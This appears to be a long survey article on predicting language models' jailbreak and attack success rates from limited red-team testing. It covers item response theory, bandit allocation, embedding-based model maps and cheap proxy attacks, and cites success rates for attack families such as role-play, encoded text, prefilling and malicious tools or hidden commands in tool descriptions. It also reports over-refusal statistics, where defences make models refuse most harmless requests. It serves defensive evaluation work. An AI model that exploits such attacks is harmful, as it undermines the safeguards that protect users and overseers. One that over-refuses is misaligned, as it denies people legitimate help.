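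Attack records can be less misleading than the records in the police model, which count only crimes. A tester who also records the number of attempts can see when an attack family has a low count because nobody tried it. But a tester who always chooses the family with the highest success rate can still miss a weakness. Suppose a family has a true ASR of 30% on a new model. The first five attempts will all fail about one time in six. The record then shows 0%, which looks like a measurement of safety. Any family with a single success ranks higher, so the tester never returns to correct the false-safe error.

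The same thing can happen without bad luck if models change. An attack family that failed on every older model may work on a new one that has learned to read a new language or use a new tool. More data on the older models would not reveal this, so some of the budget has to go to attacks that rank low on past results.

Even a small reserve of attempts can reveal low-ranked families that work well on the new model. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, a tester could set aside 100 and make five in each of 20 low-ranked families. If one of those families has an ASR of 40% on the new model, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 92%. The chance falls to 41% if the ASR is 10%, and to 5% if it is 1%. Testers can use the reserve to check the ranking, but five failed attempts aren't enough to call a family safe.

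*RedTWIZ* (2025) compares four ways to divide attempts between known and neglected attacks. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The first method takes the attacks in turn. The second usually picks the most successful attack so far but chooses at random 30% of the time. The third is Thompson sampling, here without a historical record, and the fourth gives a bonus to attacks with few attempts.

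In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, three of these methods used one attack strategy between 27 and 36 times each, with success rates of 81% to 83%. The method with 30% random choices used it only seven times, with a success rate of 57%. A strategy that works 80% of the time could easily succeed in only four of seven attempts by chance, but a tester who saw only that run would have recorded a strong attack as mediocre.

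Bandit methods aim for as many successes as possible, so they soon stop trying attacks that seem weak. A tester who wants a full vulnerability profile needs reasonably accurate success rates for those attacks too, especially before deciding to skip them. The tester can set a minimum number of attempts for every attack family and let the bandit method distribute the rest.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a record of this kind into an automated testing system. Its memory stores each attack's success rate, how many queries it takes and how many times the system has used it, along with the results of combining attacks. For each new test case, the system looks up similar past cases, and a language model chooses what to try next. The model is instructed to balance previously successful attacks with rarely used ones. A tester can also load the memory from earlier sessions,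 so results on one model can guide the testing of another.

On GPT-4o, the full system had an attack success rate of 69%, compared with 43% without the memory and 12% when it chose attacks at random. The memory also reduced the number of queries per test case from 24 to 16. It seems to have started empty in these runs and filled up during the test, so the figures measure the benefit of learning about the model under test, not how well a memory from one model works on another. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may find narrow weaknesses specific to one model, and that generalising from them could create a "false sense of security".

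The success rates in such a memory also depend on which requests the system chose to use each attack on. An attack that the system uses only on easy requests will look stronger than it is. To compare the best combinations of attacks, Zhou and colleagues reran each one on a standard set of requests instead of relying on the stored rates. Testers should do the same before adding an adaptive system's attacks to an attack-results matrix.

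## Can a few underlying traits summarise a model's weaknesses?

Class averages work best when models fall into clear groups. A tester can instead place every model on one or more continuous scales. In the invented table from the first section, role-play ASR falls almost linearly as encoded-text ASR rises across models A to D. The best-fitting line predicts a role-play ASR of 15% for model F, whose encoded-text ASR is 60%. Averaging C and D gives the same forecast, but requires the tester to sort models into classes first.

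Model E's rate on encoded text is 5%, so the line predicts 64% on role-play, but the true rate is also 5%. E resists both kinds of attack, so a tester needs at least one more number to describe it. These numbers, called traits, are estimated from some of a model's results and used to predict the others. They are statistical summaries and may not correspond to any mechanism inside the model. If two or three traits were enough, a tester could predict most of a new model's profile from a few queries.

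### Item response theory

Designers of school exams developed a method for this, item response theory (IRT), which estimates a person's ability from answers to questions of differing difficulty. In safety testing, the language model takes the exam, each prompt is a question (an "item"), and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a safe response as

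P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model responds safely half the time, so a prompt that draws harmful answers from most models has a high difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability of a safe response changes with ability around that point.

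Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and two items each have a discrimination of 2. If the items have difficulties of 0 and 2, the probabilities of a safe response are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12, so the expected attack success rates are 12% and 88%. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the probabilities of a safe response would be 0.62 and 0.38, and the model's responses would provide much less information about its ability.

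Software estimates all these values together from a table of which models responded safely to which prompts. A tester can then place a new model on the same scale as the old ones even if it received different prompts, because the estimate, unlike a plain success rate, accounts for how difficult the prompts were. In the simpler Rasch model, every prompt has the same discrimination.

With a single trait and positive discriminations, a safer model is safer on every item. Model A is better than model C at resisting encoded text but worse at resisting role-play, so a single value of θ for each model cannot reproduce both results. Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability.

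### Three traits in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such traits in the responses of 192 language models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model one ability score per benchmark. For the 134 language models with complete results, they then used factor analysis to look for a smaller set of traits that could explain the correlations between these scores.

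One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- **Refusal strictness** links HarmBench (here a set of harmful requests, not the judge of the same name), SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end.
- **Truthfulness** links TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
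- **Contextual harm** links AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. Models that score high on this trait also tend to score high on refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.65).

The evidence for a second trait is much stronger than the evidence for a third. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multi-trait models directly to the individual responses, adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for held-out language models. Adding a third helped less than half as much, and the two-trait model scored better on one standard criterion. Their firm conclusion is therefore that there are at least two traits.

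The third trait may also partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for particular phrases. Models that word their refusals in an unusual way could do badly on both for that reason alone. Each benchmark kept its own judge, so these data don't show whether poor results on both come from a shared weakness or a shared scoring error.

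The 77% figure also describes benchmark-level abilities, so it doesn't mean that a tester can predict 77% of a model's individual responses. Replacing eight numbers per model with three does save some effort.

### Why refusing more raises some scores and lowers others

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. A model that becomes more reluctant to answer anything will do better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Across the 134 models, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard.

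A plain average of the three scores therefore combines measures that run in opposite directions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce the models' ranking on this average from 25 well-chosen prompts and reached a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. A forecaster should check what a high score means in each column of an attack-results matrix before averaging or compressing the columns.

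Making a model more resistant to attacks can also make it refuse most harmless requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a defence that cut attack success to 5.46% but led to refusals of 75.96% of harmless requests. Developers can avoid some of these refusals through their choice of training method. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two methods that made a model equally safe on HarmBench. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the model refused 53% before training, 66% after one method and almost all after the other.

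A tester probably can't predict a new model's resistance to harmful prompts from how many harmless ones it refuses, which suggests that strictness is not a reliable trait. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones across 21 open-weight models. Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were below 1%.

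The two studies used different models and different harmful prompts, and Al Hasan and Biswas correlated raw percentages. Several of their models almost never complied with harmful requests, which left little variation to correlate. Strictness may still be a real tendency across a large and varied set of models. But Airavata shows that a tester who took frequent refusals as evidence of safety could make a false-safe error.

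### Choosing the next prompt

Once a tester has estimates for the items, the test can adapt to each model. Exam designers call this computerised adaptive testing. The tester starts with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, sends the most informative prompt, updates the estimate and repeats. The usual measure of how informative an item is, its Fisher information, is

I = a²P(1 − P).

P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so the most informative item is one that the model is equally likely to pass or fail. Doubling an item's discrimination makes it four times as informative at that point. For a model with an ability of 1, an item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1 has an information value of 1. If its difficulty were 0 or 2, the value would be 0.42, and the tester would need about 24 such items to learn as much as from ten items with a difficulty of 1.

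Suppose the tester starts with an ability estimate of 0, assumes abilities follow a standard bell curve, and sends a prompt with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0. A safe response raises the estimate to about 0.5, and an unsafe one lowers it to about −0.5. The next prompt should have a difficulty close to the new estimate.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on held-out models. With about ten adaptively chosen prompts, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random prompts. Those benchmarks have between 296 and 1,318 usable prompts, so using ten reduces the number of prompts by 97% to 99%. With 25 prompts, the advantage over random prompts fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random prompts were as good or better for five of the eight benchmarks.

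In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well a short test reproduces the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. The table shows how many adaptively chosen prompts they needed for a rank correlation of at least 0.90, and how well the same number of randomly chosen prompts did.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
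|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On a sixth benchmark, SafetyBench, the adaptive method had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 prompts, while random selection reached it with about 556. The two studies' results also differ on HarmBench. Random prompts ranked the models as well as adaptive prompts did in this study, while adaptive prompts estimated the score better in the other.

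Spagliardi and colleagues explain why random selection catches up with the adaptive method on AIR-Bench. Only a few of its prompts separate models sharply. The adaptive method uses those first and soon runs out, while a larger random sample is more likely to include some of them. By about 50 prompts, the two methods rank the models almost equally well.

A correct ranking may be enough to decide which model to test first, but it doesn't give an attack success rate (ASR). Estimated scores are also too rough for some decisions. The 25-prompt test of refusal strictness by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random prompts. A tester can use an estimate like that to order further tests, but not to distinguish an ASR of 1% from one of 5%.

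IRT spreads out models that look almost equally safe. In the Anthropic Red Team results, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.2 to 6.1. The difference can matter because an attacker who can retry would usually need far fewer attempts at an ASR of 4% than at 0.1%. But a model that responds safely 99.9% of the time has failed on only about one prompt in 1,000, so its exact place on the scale depends on very few responses.

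A tester who wants only a total score may not need to estimate a trait, because simpler statistics may predict the score better. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) chose questions that were informative about the full score but didn't duplicate one another, then predicted that score with a form of regression that also uses pairs of answers. On capability benchmarks, this gave smaller errors than IRT-based methods when there were 30 or more models to learn from, but the advantage disappeared with very few models.

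### Filling in a table of scores

The methods so far need a record of every response, but many attack records contain only percentages. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, looked for traits in published benchmark scores. They collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly of capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Only 23% of the cells in their table had a score. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the others with

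predicted score = overall average + model adjustment + benchmark adjustment + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The two u's are the model's traits, and the two v's are how strongly the benchmark depends on each. Percentages are first converted to a scale that spreads out scores near 0 and 100. A table that two traits can reproduce in this way has rank 2. In tests on hidden scores, predictions with two traits were more accurate than predictions with more.

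When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. They also simulated the arrival of new models by predicting the scores of each of 27 models from those of models released earlier and a few of its own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error on the hidden scores because they count the known scores as predictions with no error. Some of the 27 models had little more than 20 scores in total, so ten known scores could make up almost half of those counted.

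An attack-results matrix has the same shape as BenchPress's matrix of benchmark scores, and a tester could fill its gaps with the same formula. But it may not have the same simple structure. The first trait in BenchPress is general capability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it, but the benchmark labelled "Safety" is among the five most weakly linked to it. A model's mathematics and coding scores are therefore likely to predict its safety less well than its other capabilities.

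### Do the traits extend to attacks?

Most of the prompts behind the three safety traits are direct requests. AHB is the closest to a jailbreak test, because it measures how well models handle changes in style. AHB scores depend on refusal strictness, which is some evidence that the trait extends to disguised requests. But none of the eight benchmarks covers attacks that build up over several messages or prompt injection through a tool. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a model could resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

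MCP-SafetyBench, Zong and colleagues' set of attacks on tool-using agents, is a harder test of whether a few traits can summarise a model's weaknesses, because ten of the 13 models tested had uneven defences. Zong and colleagues called a model's defences uneven if its success rates across the 20 attack types met any of three conditions, such as a standard deviation above 30 percentage points.

A single trait could still summarise models' weaknesses when each model resists some types of attack better than other types. If some types are harder to resist, they will succeed more often against every model. But a single trait can't explain two models having opposite weaknesses, as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini have here.

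| Model | Malicious tool with a name like a trusted one | Command hidden in a tool's description | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 13% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 39% | 84% | 48% |

The first type has 23 test cases and the second has 31, so such large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between the two types across all 13 models, calculated from the published rates, is about −0.2, so a model's rate on one type would have been little help in predicting its rate on the other.

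Some attack types are correlated. Misleading names and biased wording in tool descriptions both affect which tool an agent chooses, and the correlation between these two attack types is about 0.7. Both also became more successful when Zong and colleagues added a safety prompt to users' requests, by 9 points for misleading names and 7 points for biased wording. Attack success fell by 21 points for theft of passwords and other credentials, and by only about one point on average over all attacks.

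Susceptibility to misleading tool choices may therefore be a separate trait from refusing openly harmful instructions. This is tentative, because two pairs of attack types and 13 models are too few to establish underlying traits. Several of the other types have so few cases that a single result changes the rate by 50 points or more. A proper factor analysis would need many more models and at least a few dozen cases of each type.

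### Models outside the record

Item estimates come from a particular set of models, and Spagliardi and colleagues caution against treating them as permanent properties of the prompts. A prompt that separates today's models well may be useless once every new model refuses it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which introduced the adaptive method Spagliardi and colleagues used, found a similar effect on a capability benchmark, where the most informative questions changed drastically as a model improved during training.

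The choice of reference models matters most when the new model is better than nearly all of them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted models' capabilities by comparing them with reference models. Removing the stronger reference models worsened the predictions much more than removing the weaker ones. If the same is true of safety traits, a large collection of old models will not make up for missing recent, well-defended ones.

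An item can also be harder for one group of models than for another of the same ability, which exam designers call differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for this between translations of the same benchmark questions. Testers could also check for it between vendors. For example, if one vendor had trained its models on a well-known set of attack prompts, those prompts would make its models look safer than they are.

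An item can also look highly discriminating by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half and measured them again in the other, where they kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. With a method that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, the items kept 76%. The same selection effect makes saved attacks look stronger than they are.

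A tester can guard against outdated estimates by adding random prompts to the adaptive ones. If the two sets give very different success rates for a new model, the old item estimates probably don't fit it. For single-message tests, where each query takes few resources, using 50 or 100 random prompts alone may be better. They gave results about as accurate as adaptive selection on most of these benchmarks, and their raw success rate doesn't depend on how earlier models behaved.

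## How well can a few probes place a new model among models already tested?

Item response theory reduces every answer to safe or unsafe, so a one-line refusal counts the same as one that gives reasons and suggests an alternative. The jailbreak study by Helm and colleagues uses the full text of the answers instead. A tester sends the new model a few probes that the older models have answered, finds the older models that answered most similarly, and forecasts the new model's ASR from theirs.

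### From answers to a forecast

To compare answers, the tester needs an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. If a model has answered a probe several times, the tester averages its lists. Helm and colleagues collected one answer per probe, so they used each list as it was. The distance between models i and k over m probes is

D(i, k) = √[ (‖xᵢ₁ − xₖ₁‖² + … + ‖xᵢₘ − xₖₘ‖²) / m ],

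where xᵢ₁ is model i's list for the first probe and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. Dividing by m stops the distance from growing just because the tester used more probes.

In the invented example below, P, Q and R are known models and S is new. There are two probes, and each list has only two numbers.

| Model | Answer to probe 1 | Answer to probe 2 | Distance from S | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
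| P | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | 1 | 60% |
| Q | (4, 1) | (3, 5) | 2 | 50% |
| R | (5, 5) | (6, 7) | 5 | 10% |
| S | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | – | ? |

On each probe, R's answer differs from S's by 3 in the first number and 4 in the second, so the distance between them is √(9 + 16) = 5. The forecast for S is the average ASR of its two nearest neighbours, which is 55%. Averaging all three known models would have given 40%.

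Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers per answer. The next step, multidimensional scaling, gives each model a position on a map with only a few dimensions, keeping the distances between models as close as possible to the originals. One dimension is almost enough in the example, where the method puts S at 0, P at 0.8, Q at 1.3 and R at 5.0. Helm and colleagues, who call such an arrangement of models a behavioural geometry, used eight dimensions. Using 16 made no difference, but with only one the map lost most of its advantage over counting successful probes.

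*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which the estimated positions approach the true ones as the tester adds probes and collects more answers to each. The proof doesn't cover whether models that are close together also have similar attack success rates, so that has to be tested.

The map uses no success rates, so a tester can place a new model on it without judging any of the model's answers. The forecast still depends on a judge, because a judge produced the neighbours' success rates.

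### The 82-model experiment

The 82 models came from 24 providers and ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B to large proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three had too many failed queries, leaving 79 for the prediction tests. Helm and colleagues took their 2,622 probes from MultiBreak, a benchmark of attacks that build up over several messages, and sent only the last message of each attack. The probes cover 11 categories of harm, such as financial fraud and hate speech, and include 254 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in form or style.

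The main judge was keyword matching, which gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 51%. On a sample of 493 probes, GPT-4o mini as judge gave 23%. The two judges ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.87), but a forecast of 50% would mean something quite different under each. The paper describes the overall ASR as including the harmless probes, so a model that answered all of those and refused everything else would score about 10%.

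Helm and colleagues split the 79 models at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. For each split, they drew between one and 100 probes at random and tried to predict each test model's ASR over the full set. They compared the map with four simpler forecasts:

- the average ASR of the training models;
- the average of the same provider's training models;
- direct sampling, the new model's success rate on the drawn probes;
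- a Rasch model fitted to the training models' results.

Direct sampling is very noisy with few probes. If a model's true ASR is 50%, five probes can give only 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and the estimate will be off by 19 percentage points on average. With 50 probes, the average error falls to about 6 points. The map gives a reasonable forecast from very few probes because it uses the neighbours' long records, but some error remains however many probes the tester sends, since the neighbours are different models.

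It therefore makes sense to combine the map's forecast with the direct sample. Helm and colleagues took a weighted average of them and chose the weights by testing them on the training models. The direct sample got 17% of the weight with one probe and 84% with 50. This is the same compromise as partial pooling, except that the group consists of the models that behave most like the new one.

With five probes and keyword matching, the map alone had an average error 3.1 points lower than direct sampling, and combining the two gave an error 5.2 points lower than direct sampling. The combination's advantage fell to 2.4 points with ten probes and 0.3 with 50. The combination also had a lower error than the same-provider average from the first probe under keyword matching, and under both judges once five probes were used.

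With ten or more probes, the Rasch model was more accurate than the map alone, although it ignores the wording of the answers. The most accurate method at almost every budget combined the map, the Rasch model and direct sampling. With five probes, its average error was 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. An error of about 11 points is small enough to sort models roughly, but a model with a forecast of 15% could easily have a true rate of 5% or 25%.

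Helm and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could pick out the most susceptible quarter of models. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to that quarter, and recall is the share of the quarter that the tester flags. If the quarter contains seven models and the tester flags seven, six of them correctly, both are 86%. Flagging more models usually raises recall and lowers precision, so researchers plot precision against recall and summarise the trade-off as the area under the curve. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one about 0.25.

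Combining the map with direct sampling gave a score of 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50, which is about 2% of the full set. Much of the 0.94 comes from direct sampling, since the map alone scored 0.87 with 50 probes. The map contributed more with five probes, when it scored 0.67 alone and direct sampling scored 0.59.

So a tester who can run 50 short prompts gains very little from the map. The map would be more useful where each probe takes many steps, as in tests of agents, but the experiment included no such tests. A model outside the most susceptible quarter may still be far from safe, because the average ASR across all the models was 51% under keyword matching.

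### Profile classes on the map

The map only weakly supports sorting models into profile classes. When Helm and colleagues grouped all 82 models by distance, the best division was into three groups of 67, 12 and 3. Its silhouette score was only 0.25, where 1 would mean perfectly separated groups. The largest group included models from most of the providers, so knowing that a new model belongs to it would help little in predicting that model's ASR.

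The group of three is more informative because it shows a resemblance that a forecast based on vendor would have missed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Inflection 3 Productivity and Zhipu's GLM-5 come from different vendors, but all have an unusually low attack success rate (ASR) and a distinctive way of refusing.

Averaging over neighbours can also mislead when a model's group is small. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the new model and the tester averaged its five nearest neighbours, at least three would come from outside its group and would probably push the forecast up. That error would only lead to extra testing. For an unusually vulnerable model, averaging would pull the forecast down and could make the tester wrongly predict that the model is safe.

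### Why harmless probes also work

Helm and colleagues built a separate map from each category of probe, using 70 probes at a time, and used each map to predict the ASR in every category. Every map predicted ASR with less error than simply using the average over all models, and most also beat the same-provider average. The map built from harmless probes was about as accurate as the median map built from harmful ones, so a tester may be able to estimate a model's susceptibility without sending it any harmful requests.

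Part of the reason is probably that these harmless probes look like harmful ones. A cautious model may refuse them or add warnings, and is likely to be cautious with real attacks too. This can't be the whole explanation, since Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. But they counted only refusals, whereas an embedding also reflects an answer's length, tone and wording.

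Training can also leave traces in answers on unrelated subjects. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama 2 7B on questions and answers from a public website. The fine-tuning data included material on politics and government for only half of the copies. The researchers then used the copies' answers to new questions to try to tell the two halves apart. Ten questions about politics worked about as well as 50 on unrelated topics. The unrelated questions helped somewhat because fine-tuning on different text had changed how the two halves wrote in general.

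Harmless answers may mainly reveal a model's relatives, which would be less encouraging. If GPT-4o's style places it next to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the forecast will be good even if style has nothing to do with safety. The comparison with the same-provider average doesn't rule this out, because the map could be placing the model near its closest relative from that provider.

The 2024 study offers some evidence that a model's behaviour provides information beyond what its relatives provide. It covered 58 models, many of them fine-tuned from one another or merged together, and predicted how toxic and how biased their output was. With enough probes, the nearest model on the map predicted this better than the average of a model's direct relatives. However, the nearest model could itself be a relative, so settling the question would require a test that excludes relatives.

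### New vendors and new generations

The jailbreak study split its 79 models at random, so a test model could have close relatives among the 50 training models. For example, the collection included GPT-4o and two dated versions of it. When one of the three was in the test set, there was an 87% chance that at least one of the others was in the training set. The collection also had 12 models from OpenAI and 11 from Google, so a test model from either company almost always had relatives in the training set. The results therefore apply much more to a new model from a vendor already in the collection than to the first model from a new vendor.

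A theoretical result helps to explain why this matters. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, show that the error of a forecast from the single nearest neighbour is at most

γ × (2c + δ).

δ is the estimated distance from the new model to its nearest neighbour, c is the largest error in any model's estimated position, and γ is the most a score can change per unit of distance. Measuring the answers better reduces c, but reducing δ requires a more similar reference model. The bound also assumes that γ exists, meaning that similar answers always go with similar scores. A model that answers probes much like its neighbours but has one unusual weakness would break that assumption.

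The same researchers tested the method with whole families of models left out, such as all versions of Llama. They predicted scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, not attack results. The table shows the average error in percentage points for two of their four benchmarks. The map forecasts here use linear regression on a model's position, which was more accurate than averaging its neighbours' scores.

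| Benchmark | Method | 1 question | 4 questions | 16 questions | 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | Average of other models | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Medical exam | Direct sampling | 42.9 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Medical exam | Map | 11.7 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics | Average of other models | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics | Direct sampling | 35.3 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
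| Mathematics | Map | 14.7 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

With very few questions, the map still did better than direct sampling, so its success doesn't depend entirely on relatives. On mathematics, direct sampling was ahead by the time 16 questions had been asked. With fewer than ten questions, some random sets produced much worse maps than others. The researchers suggest drawing many candidate sets and keeping the one whose map best fits the known scores of the reference models, which requires no new queries.

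A model that is stronger than every reference model may be harder to place than a vendor's first model. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a benchmark score from a subset of its questions, across 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on similarity between models. When the new models were stronger than those used for training, accuracy fell markedly, and few methods beat simply averaging the scores on a random sample of questions.

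Averages over neighbours are also limited to the range of the reference models' scores. If every reference model has an ASR between 10% and 80% on some set of attacks, the forecast for a new model will also fall between 10% and 80%, even if its actual ASR is 0% or 100%.

A tester can at least look for signs that a prediction may be unreliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the accuracy of predicted benchmark scores depended partly on whether similar models were available and how recent the training models were. They combined such factors with how much several prediction methods disagreed to give each prediction a 90% interval. For an attack forecast, a large distance between the new model and the nearest tested model would be a reason to widen the interval or rely on direct sampling.

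### Records without shared probes

The original method compares only answers to identical probes, but attack records from different testers often have few prompts in common. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, remove this requirement by also comparing answers to similar questions. The similarity between models i and k is a weighted average over every pair of a question j put to i and a question l put to k:

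A(i, k) = Σ q(j, l) r(xᵢⱼ, xₖₗ) / Σ q(j, l).

Here r measures how similar the two answers are, and the weight q measures how similar the two questions are. If q were 1 for identical questions and 0 for all others, only shared probes would count, as in the original method. The squared distance needed for the map is A(i, i) + A(k, k) − 2A(i, k).

The test of the new method covered 93 models and 18 capability tasks. Each model got its own random questions, and every other model from the same developer was left out. With one question per task, the new method's average error was 13.7 points, compared with 17.1 for the original method and 29.2 for direct sampling. With eight questions per task, direct sampling had a lower error (9.2 points) than the new method (10.9), and a combination of the two had the lowest (7.3).

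The researchers created the gaps in their data by deleting results at random. In real records, the gaps depend on who developed the model, when it was released and what result testers expected. Testers also often keep only the attack prompts that worked, which the experiment didn't cover.

### What the jailbreak forecasts cover

The 82-model experiment predicts success rates, overall or for a category of harm. It doesn't predict whether a particular prompt will work.

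The categories are also subjects, such as fraud or drugs, rather than techniques, such as role-play or encoded text. From an accurate forecast for fraud, a tester would learn how often the model helps with fraud in response to MultiBreak's prompts, but not whether disguising the request as code would work better than building up to it. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the map can fill in a vulnerability profile by attack family. The same method could be applied to an attack-results matrix with one column per family, but a few probes might reveal more about how strict a model is in general than about how families differ.

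Each attack was a single, fixed message. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that sending only the last message of a sequence may lose much of what makes a gradual attack effective. An attacker who revises the prompt after each refusal could find weaknesses that no fixed set reveals. The models had no tools and, in this experiment, no system prompt, so the forecasts don't cover prompt injection or most deployed systems.

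### Cheap attacks as a guide to expensive ones

Another way to save effort is to test every new model with an attack that needs little compute and use the result to predict how the model will fare against attacks that need much more. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tried this on 33 small open-weight models, using 300 harmful requests. They combined six attack methods into a simulated attacker that tried 727 prompts for each request. The attacker succeeded if at least one prompt worked, which is a demanding standard because a model had to resist all 727. The full experiment involved more than seven million attempts.

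Researchers compared three proxies, which are faster substitutes for the six slower attacks. Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words that agree to the request. An embedding-space attack changes the numbers the model converts its input into, so it requires access to the model's internals. On one high-end processor, the six attacks together took about 29 minutes per request, while direct prompting and prefilling took a second each and the embedding-space attack took about five seconds. For all 300 requests, that is roughly 144 hours per model for the six attacks and five minutes for direct prompting.

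Of the three proxies, direct prompting best predicted how the models ranked by the simulated attacker's success rate. Across six model families, its rank correlation with that rate was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. It also ranked variants of Llama 3 8B, including versions trained to resist attacks, at least as well as the others did.

The success rates of direct requests were much less useful as numbers. Direct requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on most models, even where the simulated attacker often succeeded, and exceeded 5% only on models that the attacker broke almost every time, so a straight line fits the relationship badly. The study's best linear correlation, 0.87, appears to be for the embedding-space attack. If direct requests succeed 2% of the time on a new model, a tester would need results from other models with similar rates to forecast how often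 the compute-intensive attacks will succeed.

Such low rates are also hard to measure, because a small sample often contains no successes. In the study, direct prompting gave the best ranking only with 50 or more requests, and the embedding-space attack did better with fewer. Beyer and colleagues expect the number of requests needed to grow as models become more robust.

Beyer and colleagues predicted the results of attacks that adapt to their target, which is a harder test than the fixed prompts in the jailbreak study. But they covered only small models with downloadable weights, many of which were variants of the same few models. Both studies predict how vulnerable a model is overall, and neither tests whether a few queries can reveal which techniques work against it.

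The link between results on direct requests and results on disguised ones could also weaken. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops shared AI tests, treats ordinary safety and jailbreak resistance as related but separate properties. An earlier version of the benchmark measured the difference by sending each system plain harmful prompts, then the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. If a developer trained a model to refuse plain requests but did little about rewritten ones, the model's direct ASR would fall much further than its ASR under attack, and a tester who relied on direct prompting could make a false-safe error. Testers could check for this by running the expensive attacks on a few of the models that look safest.

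## Do attacks that work on one vendor's model work on another's?

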